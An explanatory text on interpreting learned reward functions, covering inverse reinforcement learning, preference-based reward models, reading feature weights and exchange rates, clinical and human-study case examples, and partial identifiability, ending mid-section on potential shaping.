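# Interpretability of Learned Reward Functions: Reading What an Agent Values and Testing Whether It Transfers

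## Reward functions, features and how they are learned from behaviour

A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or outcome of a task, with higher numbers for better ones. Programmers write some reward functions by hand, such as the score in a video game. For many tasks nobody can write a satisfactory one, so researchers infer a learned reward from what people do or from which of two outcomes they prefer. Researchers who work on interpretability study how a person can read a learned reward and tell what it rewards. Their work is also relevant to transfer, which is when a reward learned in one setting still produces good behaviour in another.

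Driving shows why it is hard to write a reward function by hand. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, choice of lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that they could drive competently but did not believe they could state the right weights for "driving well". Engineers in that position usually adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right.

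### The decision problem

Suppose a small robot carries a parcel from the mail room of an office building to someone's desk. Its state at any moment is where it is, whether it still has the parcel, and where people are standing. Its actions are to move one square or to wait. The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. If the wheels slip one time in twenty, the action "forward" moves the robot to the next square with probability 0.95 and leaves it in place with probability 0.05. The states, actions and dynamics, together with a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made one after another. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state.

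The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, and the discounted return of a policy $\pi$ is the expected sum

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\right].$$

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible return. Reinforcement learning methods search for such a policy, typically by trial and error, when the reward function is given.

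### Features and weighted sums

A feature is a measured property of a situation. A feature map $\phi$ turns each state into a list of such measurements. For the robot, let the first feature be 1 at the moment the parcel arrives and 0 otherwise, and let the second be 1 whenever the robot is within a metre of a person. A weighted-sum reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

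$$R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s).$$

With $w = (10, -1)$, a delivery earns 10 points and each moment close to a person costs 1.

This form has a convenient consequence, which Abbeel and Ng built their method on. Since the weights do not change over time, they come out of the expectation:

$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\right] = w\cdot E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right] = w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

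The vector $\mu(\pi)$, usually called the feature expectations, contains the policy's expected discounted total of each feature. Two policies with the same $\mu$ have the same return under every choice of weights, even if their movements look very different.

Suppose the wheels never slip, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the task ends on delivery. The robot can cross the busy lobby, passing people at steps 1 and 2, or take an empty service corridor that is two steps longer.

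| Route | Delivery total | Near-person total | Return with $w = (10, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby, arrives at step 3 | $0.9^3 = 0.729$ | $0.9 + 0.9^2 = 1.71$ | 5.58 |
| Corridor, arrives at step 5 | $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$ | 0 | 5.90 |

The corridor wins narrowly. If the penalty for being near a person shrinks below about 0.81, the lobby wins instead.

### Inferring weights from demonstrations

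Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this calculation by finding a reward function that explains a demonstrator's recorded behaviour, given the states, actions and dynamics. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) mentions a well-known case in which researchers learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from flight recordings, then used the learned reward to teach a helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

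Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began by characterising every reward function under which a known policy is optimal. Write $R$ as a column of numbers, one per state, and let $a_1$ stand for whichever action the demonstrator takes in each state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0,$$

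where the matrices $P$ hold the transition probabilities. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ lists the long-run value of each state if the demonstrator's policy continues from there. So the inequality requires that the demonstrator's action lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, as do many others, so Ng and Russell needed a way to choose among them. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient, describes their two rules of thumb. They preferred rewards that make the demonstrator's action much better than the next best one, and small rewards that are zero in most states. Both preferences fit into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For tasks with too many states to list, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted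 sum of features and used sampled trajectories (records of the states visited and actions taken).

Abbeel and Ng worked directly with feature totals. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and then repeats a short loop:

1. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator's return beats that of every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Stop if that margin is below a small number $\epsilon$.
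3. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, work out its feature totals, and add it to the collection.

When the loop stops, some random mixture of the collected policies has feature totals within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's. Its return is therefore also within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's for any true weight vector within the same limit on length. The number of demonstrations sufficient for this guarantee depends on the number of features, not the number of states, so when a task has millions of states and a dozen features, far fewer demonstrations suffice than if the number grew with the states.

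Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous, and the learned policy visibly reproduced each style. But the guarantee covers only performance. Abbeel and Ng noted that the algorithm need not recover the demonstrator's actual reward function, because many different weights can lead to the same driving.

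### Maximum entropy IRL

Real demonstrators are inconsistent. If the person steering the delivery robot takes the corridor nine times out of ten and the lobby once, no single route matches the record. Abbeel and Ng's method copes by mixing policies, but many different mixtures can match the same totals and the method has no principled way to pick one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search for a policy with a probability distribution over whole trajectories:

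$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)}.$$

Here $f_\zeta$ is the list of feature totals along trajectory $\zeta$, and $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by about 2.7. Among all distributions that match the demonstrator's average feature totals, this one has the highest entropy, so it includes no preference among trajectories beyond what the match requires. The formula is exact when the outcomes of actions are certain. When they are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues multiply by the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on the demonstrator's choices.

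Learning then means finding the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The average log-probability of the record is $w\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(w)$, with $\tilde f$ the demonstrator's average feature totals. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is

$$\nabla L(w) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid w)\,f_\zeta,$$

the demonstrator's feature totals minus the model's. If the model spends more time near people than the demonstrator did, the weight on nearness goes down.

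For the robot, with $w = (10, -1)$ and the discounted totals from the table, the two returns differ by about 0.32, so the model gives the corridor a probability of 58 percent. The model's expected near-person total is $0.42 \times 1.71 \approx 0.72$, while the demonstrator, who crossed the lobby once in ten trips, has a total of 0.17. The gradient for the near-person weight is therefore about $-0.55$, and the penalty grows. If the delivery weight stays at 10, the two totals match when the near-person weight reaches roughly $-2.1$, where the model gives the corridor a probability of 90 percent, the same as the demonstrator's rate.

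Any sizeable task has too many trajectories to list, so Ziebart and colleagues use a backward pass to compute action probabilities and a forward pass to compute how often the model visits each state. They applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with over 100,000 miles of GPS traces on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. They described each route with 22 features, including miles on each type of road and counts of each type of turn. On trips held back from training, the model's most probable route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took. A rule that always predicted the fastest route scored 72.4 percent, so most of the predictive success did not depend on learning preferences, though the learned weights added a modest but statistically significant amount.

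### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot demonstrate. Few could steer a many-jointed simulated robot through a backflip, but most can say which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned rewards from such judgements using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores:

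$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

$R(A)$ is the total reward along clip $A$. The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals, and it is one half when they are equal. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. The formula is also the maximum entropy formula for two trajectories. A judge who scored the robot's two routes by the table above would prefer the corridor 58 percent of the time.

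Fitting the model means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the difference is $w\cdot(f_A - f_B)$, so fitting is ordinary logistic regression with the feature differences as inputs and the feature weights as coefficients.

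In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to answer. A task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers assumed a 10 percent chance that an answer was random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better, and the formula alone treats such mistakes as nearly impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions more broadly that the model is a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, and that the score reflects whatever the judges responded to in the examples they saw.

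### Neural networks in place of the sum

A weighted sum cannot express every preference. If being near a person matters only while the robot is moving fast, separate weights for nearness and speed cannot capture this unless someone adds the combination as another feature. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaces the sum with a neural network, so that $R(s) = g(\phi(s), \theta)$, with parameters $\theta$ in place of the weights. Training is largely the same. The demonstrator's visits to each state minus the model's determines whether the reward there should rise or fall, and backpropagation (the standard way of computing gradients in a network) converts this difference into changes to $\theta$. If the network is just a single linear output with no constant term, the method is identical to that of Ziebart and colleagues.

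The network can take named features or raw data as input. Wulfmeier and colleagues also used layers that scan a gridded map and form their own spatial features. Christiano and colleagues' reward function for Atari games took the last four screen images as input, with no hand-made features.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the same scheme to text, with the language model as the policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the dynamics append that token to the text. Only the reward is missing, so developers have to learn it from data. They usually do this by training a reward model, a neural network that scores outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, gives the standard recipe, which is to collect pairs of answers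 in which a person chose one over the other and fit the network with the Bradley-Terry formula.

The reward function becomes harder to read with each step away from the weighted sum. When a network takes named features as input, a person can still understand the inputs, but the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so no single number describes it. When the input is pixels or tokens, the network's concepts don't come with names.

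### Why read the reward and not the policy

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that an agent's reward may be easier to understand than its policy, because a goal is often simpler than the means to it. In an example they borrow from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a visitor whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict a single turn but can predict where the car will end up. Similarly, the delivery robot's reward has only two weights, but on a floor of 400 squares with one person, its policy needs an action for each of 320,000 combinations of robot position, person position and parcel status.

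Inspecting the learned reward also helps diagnose failures. When an agent trained on that reward behaves badly, its behaviour alone does not show whether the reward was wrong or the training failed to find a good policy for it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) makes a related case for learning what to achieve separately from how to achieve it, since developers can then check the objective on its own.

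The claim that reward functions are simple is weaker than the airport example suggests. Abbeel and Ng call the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but acknowledge a difficulty in a footnote. The true reward in driving might be "our personal happiness", which is easy to state in English but very hard to write as a function of the states a machine can measure. The robot's reward function also looks simple, with only two weights, because somebody has already built a detector that finds people in a camera image. That detector may well be more complicated than the route planning. Michaud and colleagues accept that human objectives are too complicated to write out by hand, but they expect this complexity to stay roughly constant while policies grow more intricate as agents improve. They support this forecast with the airport argument but give no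 measurements.

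## Reading an agent's priorities from feature weights

A weighted sum of named features is the easiest kind of reward function to read. Suppose the delivery robot now carries cups of coffee, and a researcher has learned three weights from the choices of the people who steered it: 10 per delivery, −4 per spill and −0.1 per second. For simplicity, the discount factor is 1, so a plan's return is the sum of its feature totals, each multiplied by its weight.

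### Signs, sizes and exchange rates

The sign of a weight shows whether more of a feature raises or lowers the return when the other features stay fixed. Here deliveries raise it, while spills and time lower it. Checking signs is crude but worth doing, because a positive weight on spills would show that something was wrong with the data or the learning. If two features nearly always change together, though, the data may not determine their separate weights, so an odd sign on one of them may mean very little.

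The size of a weight is harder to interpret because it depends on the unit of measurement, so nobody can compare raw weights without knowing their units. With time measured in seconds, the weight on a spill is forty times the weight on time. If the researcher measures time in minutes instead, the weight on time becomes −6, which is larger in magnitude than the weight on a spill. A 60-second plan still loses 6 points for time, every plan has the same return as before, and the robot makes the same choices.

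Analysts often get around this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies. If trip times in the data have a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the weight on time becomes −2 per standard deviation. This makes features easier to compare, but it also makes the weights depend on the data. In a building with slow lifts, where trip times have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the same preference would have a weight of −6.

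Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate, the amount of one feature that makes up for one unit of another. A spill subtracts 4 points and each second subtracts 0.1, so avoiding a spill is worth a delay of up to 40 seconds. A delivery makes up for 100 seconds or two and a half spills. Changing units doesn't affect these trade-offs, since 40 seconds and two thirds of a minute are the same delay. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the exchange rates either, or any choice an optimal robot would make.

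The common scale does matter in the probabilistic models that researchers use to learn weights. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge picks the better of two plans 73 percent of the time if their returns differ by 1 point. Doubling all the weights widens the gap to 2 points and raises the figure to 88 percent. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently the judge chose, while their ratios show the trade-offs between features.

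People with no training in machine learning can judge an exchange rate if it is stated in familiar terms. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares a successful trip by a self-driving car, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that never moves, which in its illustration have returns of 10, −10 and −5. If a car that sets out succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes, its expected return is $10p - 10(1-p)$. This equals −5 when $p = 0.25$, so driving and staying parked are equally good even though the car crashes three times for every success. Each crash comes halfway through a trip, so the car covers $1/3 + 1/2 \approx 0.83$ trip lengths per crash. On a 10-kilometre route that is one crash every 8.3 kilometres, and the reward function favours driving whenever the car does any better than this. Few passengers would accept that crash rate, though the returns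 themselves don't look alarming.

The calculation requires a crash to score below staying parked, and staying parked to score below a successful trip. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* could estimate this crash rate that way for the reward functions in only two of the papers it examined.

### Each feature's share of the return

A weight alone does not show how much a feature matters to a particular plan, because that also depends on how much of the feature the plan involves. Multiplying the weight by the feature total gives the feature's share of the return. Consider two plans for the coffee robot:

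| Feature | Weight | Total in plan A | Share in plan A | Total in plan B | Share in plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 10 | 3 | 30 | 2 | 20 |
| Spills | −4 | 2 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Seconds | −0.1 | 60 | −6 | 30 | −3 |
| Return | | | 16 | | 17 |

Plan B wins by a point. It loses 10 points by making one fewer delivery, but gains 8 by avoiding the spills and 3 by finishing sooner. Time has the smallest raw weight, and in plan A the smallest share, but without it plan A would win by 22 to 20. The differences between two plans' shares therefore explain a choice between them better than the largest share in either plan does.

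Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, used the same decomposition to answer questions about a simulated search-and-rescue robot. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see the whole state.) The robot searches a grid for a target that it can sense only from nearby. Finding the target has a weight of 500, and visiting a cell the user has marked has a weight of 3. The robot finds the target without visiting the marked cell. The user, who now knows where the target was, asks why the robot did not visit the marked cell first and then go straight to the target.

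The feature totals, averaged over all the places where the target could have been, explain why the robot chose its policy over the user's route. The robot's policy has a total of 0.731 for finding the target and 0.036 for the marked cell, while the user's route has 0.296 and 0.684. Multiplying by the weights gives the robot's policy 365.5 points for the target and 0.1 for the cell, and the user's route 148 and 2.1. In this run the user's route would have scored higher, with a discounted return of 334 against 270, because it happened to lead to the target. The robot's policy was still the better choice for an agent that did not know where to look, because it scored higher on average.

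In a second case, the robot has a small battery and the user has marked three cells. The most valuable cell, with a weight of 3, adds nothing to the return of either plan because the battery would run too low before the robot reached it. A user who saw only the weights might have expected the robot to head for that cell first. Kraske and colleagues describe the approach through these two cases and leave translating feature totals into plain sentences for later work.

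Comparing whole plans can also check the weights. If the operators prefer plan A but the weights rank plan B higher, at least one weight must be wrong. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) develops a measure that compares a reward function's ranking of behaviour with a human stakeholder's ranking. This does not require reading the weights, so it should also work for reward functions that nobody can read. But a mismatch does not show what to fix. Plan A would overtake plan B if a delivery were worth more than 11 points, if the penalty for a spill were less than 3.5, or if the penalty per second were less than about 0.067.

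### Marginal effects in a neural network

When a neural network computes the reward from the same named features, the weight is replaced by the marginal effect, which is the change in the network's output when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. For a feature that varies smoothly, this is the partial derivative $\partial R/\partial \phi_i$. For a yes-or-no feature, it is the output with the feature present minus the output with it absent. Both calculations always give $w_i$ in a weighted sum, but in a network the result can depend on the values of the other features.

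Suppose the coffee robot's network has learned that spills are worse near people:

$$R = 10\,d - 4\,s - 3\,s\,n - 0.1\,t,$$

where $d$ counts deliveries, $s$ counts spills, $t$ is the time in seconds, and $n$ is 1 if someone is nearby and 0 otherwise. A spill in an empty corridor costs 4 points and is worth 40 seconds. A spill next to a person costs 7 and is worth 70 seconds. If one spill in ten happens near someone, the average cost is 4.3 points, which is not the cost of any actual spill. An average like this is a reasonable summary when a feature's effect barely varies. When the effect varies a lot, or changes sign, a reader needs to see it separately for each kind of situation.

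Derivatives can also miss large effects. Suppose time doesn't affect the reward until the coffee goes cold at five minutes, after which the reward is 8 points lower. Two minutes into a trip, the derivative with respect to time is zero, yet another four minutes would lower the reward by 8 points. A researcher has to try bigger changes to find this effect, but those can produce combinations that never occurred in training, such as a spill when the robot has no cups. The network will still output a number for such a case, but the training data gives no reason to trust it.

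Several standard tools for explaining neural networks calculate marginal effects in slightly different ways. One computes the gradient, the list of all partial derivatives at a given state. A saliency map usually shows only the absolute values of those derivatives, which removes their signs. LIME samples states near the given one and fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs there, using the coefficients as local weights.

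### What intensive-care clinicians aim for

In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020) used this kind of reading to study what clinicians are trying to achieve when they treat dangerously low blood pressure. The two main treatments are fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Clinicians disagree on how to apply the existing guidelines, and a clinician who describes the goal may leave out things that seem obvious.

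Their data came from 16,502 adult patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They divided each stay into half-hour steps and each treatment into five dose levels, giving 25 possible actions per step. They then used adversarial IRL, in which a second network learns to distinguish the clinicians' decisions from those of a policy trained on the current reward. The reward is adjusted until that network can no longer distinguish them. Because they could not test policies on patients, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez simulated each treatment's result by looking up similar patients in the records who had received it.

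The method splits the learned reward into a part that depends only on the patient's condition and a potential shaping term, which changes the values but not the best policy. The first part has a readable form based on interviews in which intensive-care doctors said they think in ranges, such as an acceptable or a worrying blood pressure. It divides each of five measurements (blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, and blood levels of creatinine and lactate) into low, medium and high ranges. The model learns the boundaries between ranges and assigns a number to each of the $3^5 = 243$ combinations. A penalty on the size of these numbers pushed most of them towards zero, leaving only about 73 combinations with a more than trivial reward.

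In a table like this, a measurement's marginal effect is the difference between two entries that match on the other four measurements. The reward function generally penalized low blood pressure, low urine output and a high heart rate, and rewarded normal to high blood pressure, good urine output and a steady heart rate. Creatinine, which reflects kidney function, had no strong effect, possibly because these treatments do not directly control it.

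The readable form made the reward less accurate. On patients held back from training, the policy for the readable reward chose the same pair of dose levels as the clinicians 64.43 percent of the time, compared with 71.08 percent when the reward was an ordinary neural network. Both runs started from a policy that imitated the clinicians and matched them about 73.69 percent of the time, so neither reward accounts for everything the clinicians did. Most mismatches were off by a single dose level. The worst came at high doses, where Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspect that clinicians consider factors outside the five measurements.

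A practising intensive-care specialist reviewed the readable reward. The upper boundary for blood pressure made sense to him, and the boundary for low urine output matched the point at which he would act. The lower boundary for blood pressure, around 47, was lower than he expected, but he could see a reason for it, since a doctor might step in at 55 to keep a patient from falling to 47. This illustrates how a reward differs from a rule of action, since the reward marks the condition to avoid and the policy has to act before the patient reaches it.

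The specialist also found entries in the middle of the scale that looked wrong. The model sometimes penalised bad creatinine levels more than bad blood pressure, although these treatments can do little about creatinine. When Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez trained the model several times, the combinations with the most extreme rewards stayed much the same, but the order of the middling ones changed, which is a separate reason to doubt those entries. A reader can therefore put some trust in the extremes but little in the exact ranking between them.

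This is encouraging but weak evidence that the reading is correct. Only one specialist judged it, he already had a view of what his colleagues were aiming for, and most people would expect a reward for raising blood pressure in patients with low blood pressure. The choice of features also limited what the reading could show. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez note that clinicians try to keep vasopressor doses low because the drugs carry a risk of shock. But all five features describe the patient, not the dose, so the table has no entry where that goal could appear.

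### How well people understand reward explanations

That specialist was reading about his own field, and the researchers were there to explain the table. Other users of a learned reward may have neither advantage. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) studied which explanations help people understand an agent's reward. They argue that a person who can see the gaps in what a robot has learned can teach it more efficiently.

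They distinguish explanations in terms of features from explanations in terms of behaviour. A feature explanation of the coffee robot would be that it treats a spill as being as bad as a 40-second delay. A behavioural explanation would show the robot at work, perhaps waiting 30 seconds for a crowded corridor to clear, and leave the viewer to infer its priorities by doing inverse reinforcement learning in their head. If going ahead would certainly have caused a spill, the viewer can tell that the robot will wait at least 30 seconds to avoid one, but would need more examples to learn that the limit is 40. However, the example shows directly what the robot does, which a person given only the weights would have to work out.

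People's understanding divides along similar lines. *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) tested four measures of how closely a person's understanding of a reward function matches the agent's. The results fell into two groups, which the paper calls feature alignment (agreement about which features matter and how much) and policy alignment (agreement about what to do). A person may do well on one and badly on the other, so testing whether people can recite the weights does not show whether they can predict what the agent will do.

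*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of explanation techniques in experiments with human participants. When the reward had more features, participants understood it less well and reported a higher workload. Giving them the reward information directly was effective for both simple and complex rewards, but complete or nearly complete information was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features, were the next most effective. For complex rewards, they were also associated with a lower workload, and participants rated them more favourably.

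In that study the researchers grouped the features by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generated the groups automatically. They used the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what is useful for predicting something else. It looks for groups $Z$ that maximise

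$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

Here $X$ stands for the features and $Y$ for the reward. $I(Y;Z)$ measures how much information the groups contain about the reward, and $I(X;Z)$ measures how much detail about the features they keep, which the researchers call complexity. The number $\beta$ controls how heavily the method penalizes detail. As $\beta$ rises, the method merges more features that have similar rewards. The researchers also measured distortion, the mean squared error of predicting the reward from the groups.

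In the first experiment, 51 people worked with a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1. In one version the rewards decreased steadily with distance from a single best square, and in the other they were random. Participants saw a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions, but not the true rewards. Some maps grouped squares by reward and others by row or column, which allowed high distortion without changing the complexity.

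Participants then took two tests. In the first they ranked features by importance. The score was the number of pairwise comparisons on which their ranking agreed with the true one, divided by the number of distinct comparisons in the two rankings together. In the second test they drew the best path they could across the grid, which received the score

$$1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi_H)}{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^-)},$$

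where $\xi_H$ is the participant's path, $\xi^*$ the best possible path and $\xi^-$ the worst. A perfect path scores 1 and the worst possible path scores 0. Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire about mental workload.

The researchers excluded six people who failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers. Among the remaining participants, both scores fell as distortion rose. With random rewards, the rank correlation with distortion was −0.83 for the ranking test and −0.68 for the path test. With smoothly varying rewards, it was −0.97 and −0.63. Workload rose with complexity, with a correlation of 0.53 for the random grid and 0.23 for the smooth grid, though the latter was not statistically significant. The relationship between workload and complexity was significant when the researchers combined the two grids and allowed for differences between participants.

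Part of this is true almost by definition, since nobody can rank two squares correctly if the map has merged them. The gap between the two tests is more informative. In the combined analysis, the fitted line at zero distortion gives a path score of about 1 but a ranking score of only 0.35. If both rankings contain the same number of comparisons, a score of 0.35 means they agree on roughly half. People could apparently find a nearly perfect path while making many mistakes about how the features compare, perhaps because a path crosses only a few squares.

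A second experiment, with 47 people, used colours instead of squares. Participants collected coloured samples whose value depended on how much blue they contained. The ranking score again fell as distortion increased, though less steeply, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.40 for the two reward functions tested. The path score was not significantly related to distortion this time. Sanneman and colleagues note that the colour maps were more complicated to look at, and advise researchers to take care in how they display such explanations. In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), Sanneman reports the same trade-off between giving people complete information and limiting their workload, across experiments that varied the number of features, tasks and agents. She also concludes that an abstraction has to suit the user and setting.

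These studies tested whether people can understand a reward function that the researchers had chosen and knew to be correct. Checking a learned reward function is harder because it requires noticing what is wrong with it.

### Correcting a reward by rejecting its explanation

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) present a method for this in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from data in which the driver always stops for people walking dogs. Dogs never appear alone in the data, so the driver's behaviour fits a reward for stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. The car should stop for pedestrians or dogs. If it learns to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, it may hit a stray dog, and no test on the recorded situations would reveal the problem.

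An explanation can reveal it. The method works as follows:

1. From rankings of recorded trajectories, the algorithm calculates how probable each candidate reward function is, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and selects the most probable one.
2. A tester picks a situation from the data, such as a dog with its owner, and asks for an explanation. The system reports the reward there and how much each feature contributes.
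3. The tester accepts or rejects the explanation. Seeing a low weight on dogs, they should reject it, even though the reward itself is correct for that situation.
4. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the correct contributions or looks at an explanation from another candidate reward and picks the better of the two.
5. The algorithm rules out reward functions that conflict with these answers, selects the most probable one that remains, and repeats the process until its explanations pass every test.

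The tester only has to notice that the explanation gives the wrong reason for stopping, without having to imagine a stray dog in advance.

For a weighted-sum reward, the gradient is the list of weights. Mahmud and colleagues therefore prove that one correct gradient explanation from the tester is enough to identify the reward completely, but a tester who can supply that explanation already knows all the weights. It is more realistic to ask the tester to choose between two explanations. Each choice halves the set of possible weights on average, so seven choices would eliminate more than 99 percent of it. The proof of this halving assumes that the explanations are random vectors, which they may not be in practice. The experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

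Saliency maps are less informative than feature weights because they omit the weights' signs. Even a perfect map of a reward with $d$ features is consistent with up to $2^d$ different rewards, or 32 if there are five features.

The researchers tested the method in five small simulated worlds. In each, the training data omitted some situations or contained features that always occurred together, and the test situations were different. In WaterWorld, for example, the water to avoid was always in the same places during training but scattered during testing. The numbers below are the average rewards that the resulting policies earned in the test worlds under the true reward function.

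| Test world | Rankings of trajectories only | With choices between gradients | With choices between saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld (avoid water) | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk (stop for people and dogs) | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand (avoid lava never seen in training) | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav (choose safe, comfortable roads) | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
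| CoinRush (collect coins, avoid enemies) | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Choices between gradients brought the reward close to the best possible in four of the five worlds. More data of the original kind helped less. After 128 training trajectories, weighted sums stopped improving at predicting which of two test trajectories was better, because the additional training trajectories contained no new situations.

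The DogWalk results show how much the sign of a weight can matter. Saliency maps correctly identified dogs as important but could not show whether stopping for them was good or bad, and the resulting policy did far worse than one trained without explanations. In WaterWorld, where the learner only had to find out which feature mattered, saliency maps worked as well as gradients. A policy with a high average reward can still be dangerous. When the feedback in DogWalk consisted of choices between gradients, the average reward was almost perfect, but the car still ran into people or dogs about 11 percent of the time.

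Mahmud and colleagues describe no human testers in these experiments, and their proofs assume that every answer is correct. Real testers would make mistakes. For weighted-sum rewards, the method gives zero probability to any reward function that conflicts with even one answer, so a single wrong answer could permanently rule out the reward function the tester wants.

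## Why different reward functions fit the same behaviour

Researchers usually read a learned reward to find out what the demonstrator valued. But many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, and a learning algorithm returns only one of them. Statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable when even unlimited data would narrow it down only to a set of candidates. An agent may behave perfectly well with any reward function in the set, but two of them can differ in the sign of a reward or in the relative weight of two features. A researcher's conclusions about the demonstrator's values can therefore depend heavily on which one the algorithm returns.

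### Zero rewards and rescaled rewards

The simplest candidate is a reward of zero everywhere, which Ng and Russell needed extra rules of thumb to exclude. Probabilistic models exclude it without such rules, because a zero reward makes all trajectories equally likely, which does not fit the behaviour of someone who takes the service corridor nine times out of ten.

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks policies, as with the coffee robot's weights, but multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking. Numerical closeness is therefore a poor test of whether two reward functions agree. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function whose values are all close to zero is numerically almost identical to its negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders.

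Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves the best behaviour unchanged only if the task never ends. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.9, one extra point per step raises every policy's return by 10, so their ranking stays the same. In a task that ends, the extra points reward delay. A delivery robot that earned 2 extra points for every step before a 10-point delivery would earn the most by never delivering.

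### Potential shaping

A less obvious change starts from a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose an agent walks along a chain from A to B to a goal, where the task ends. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Let the potential be 5 at B and 0 elsewhere.

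| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | $0 + 0.9\times 5 - 0 = 4.5$ |
| B to goal | 1 | $1 + 0 - 5 = -4$ |
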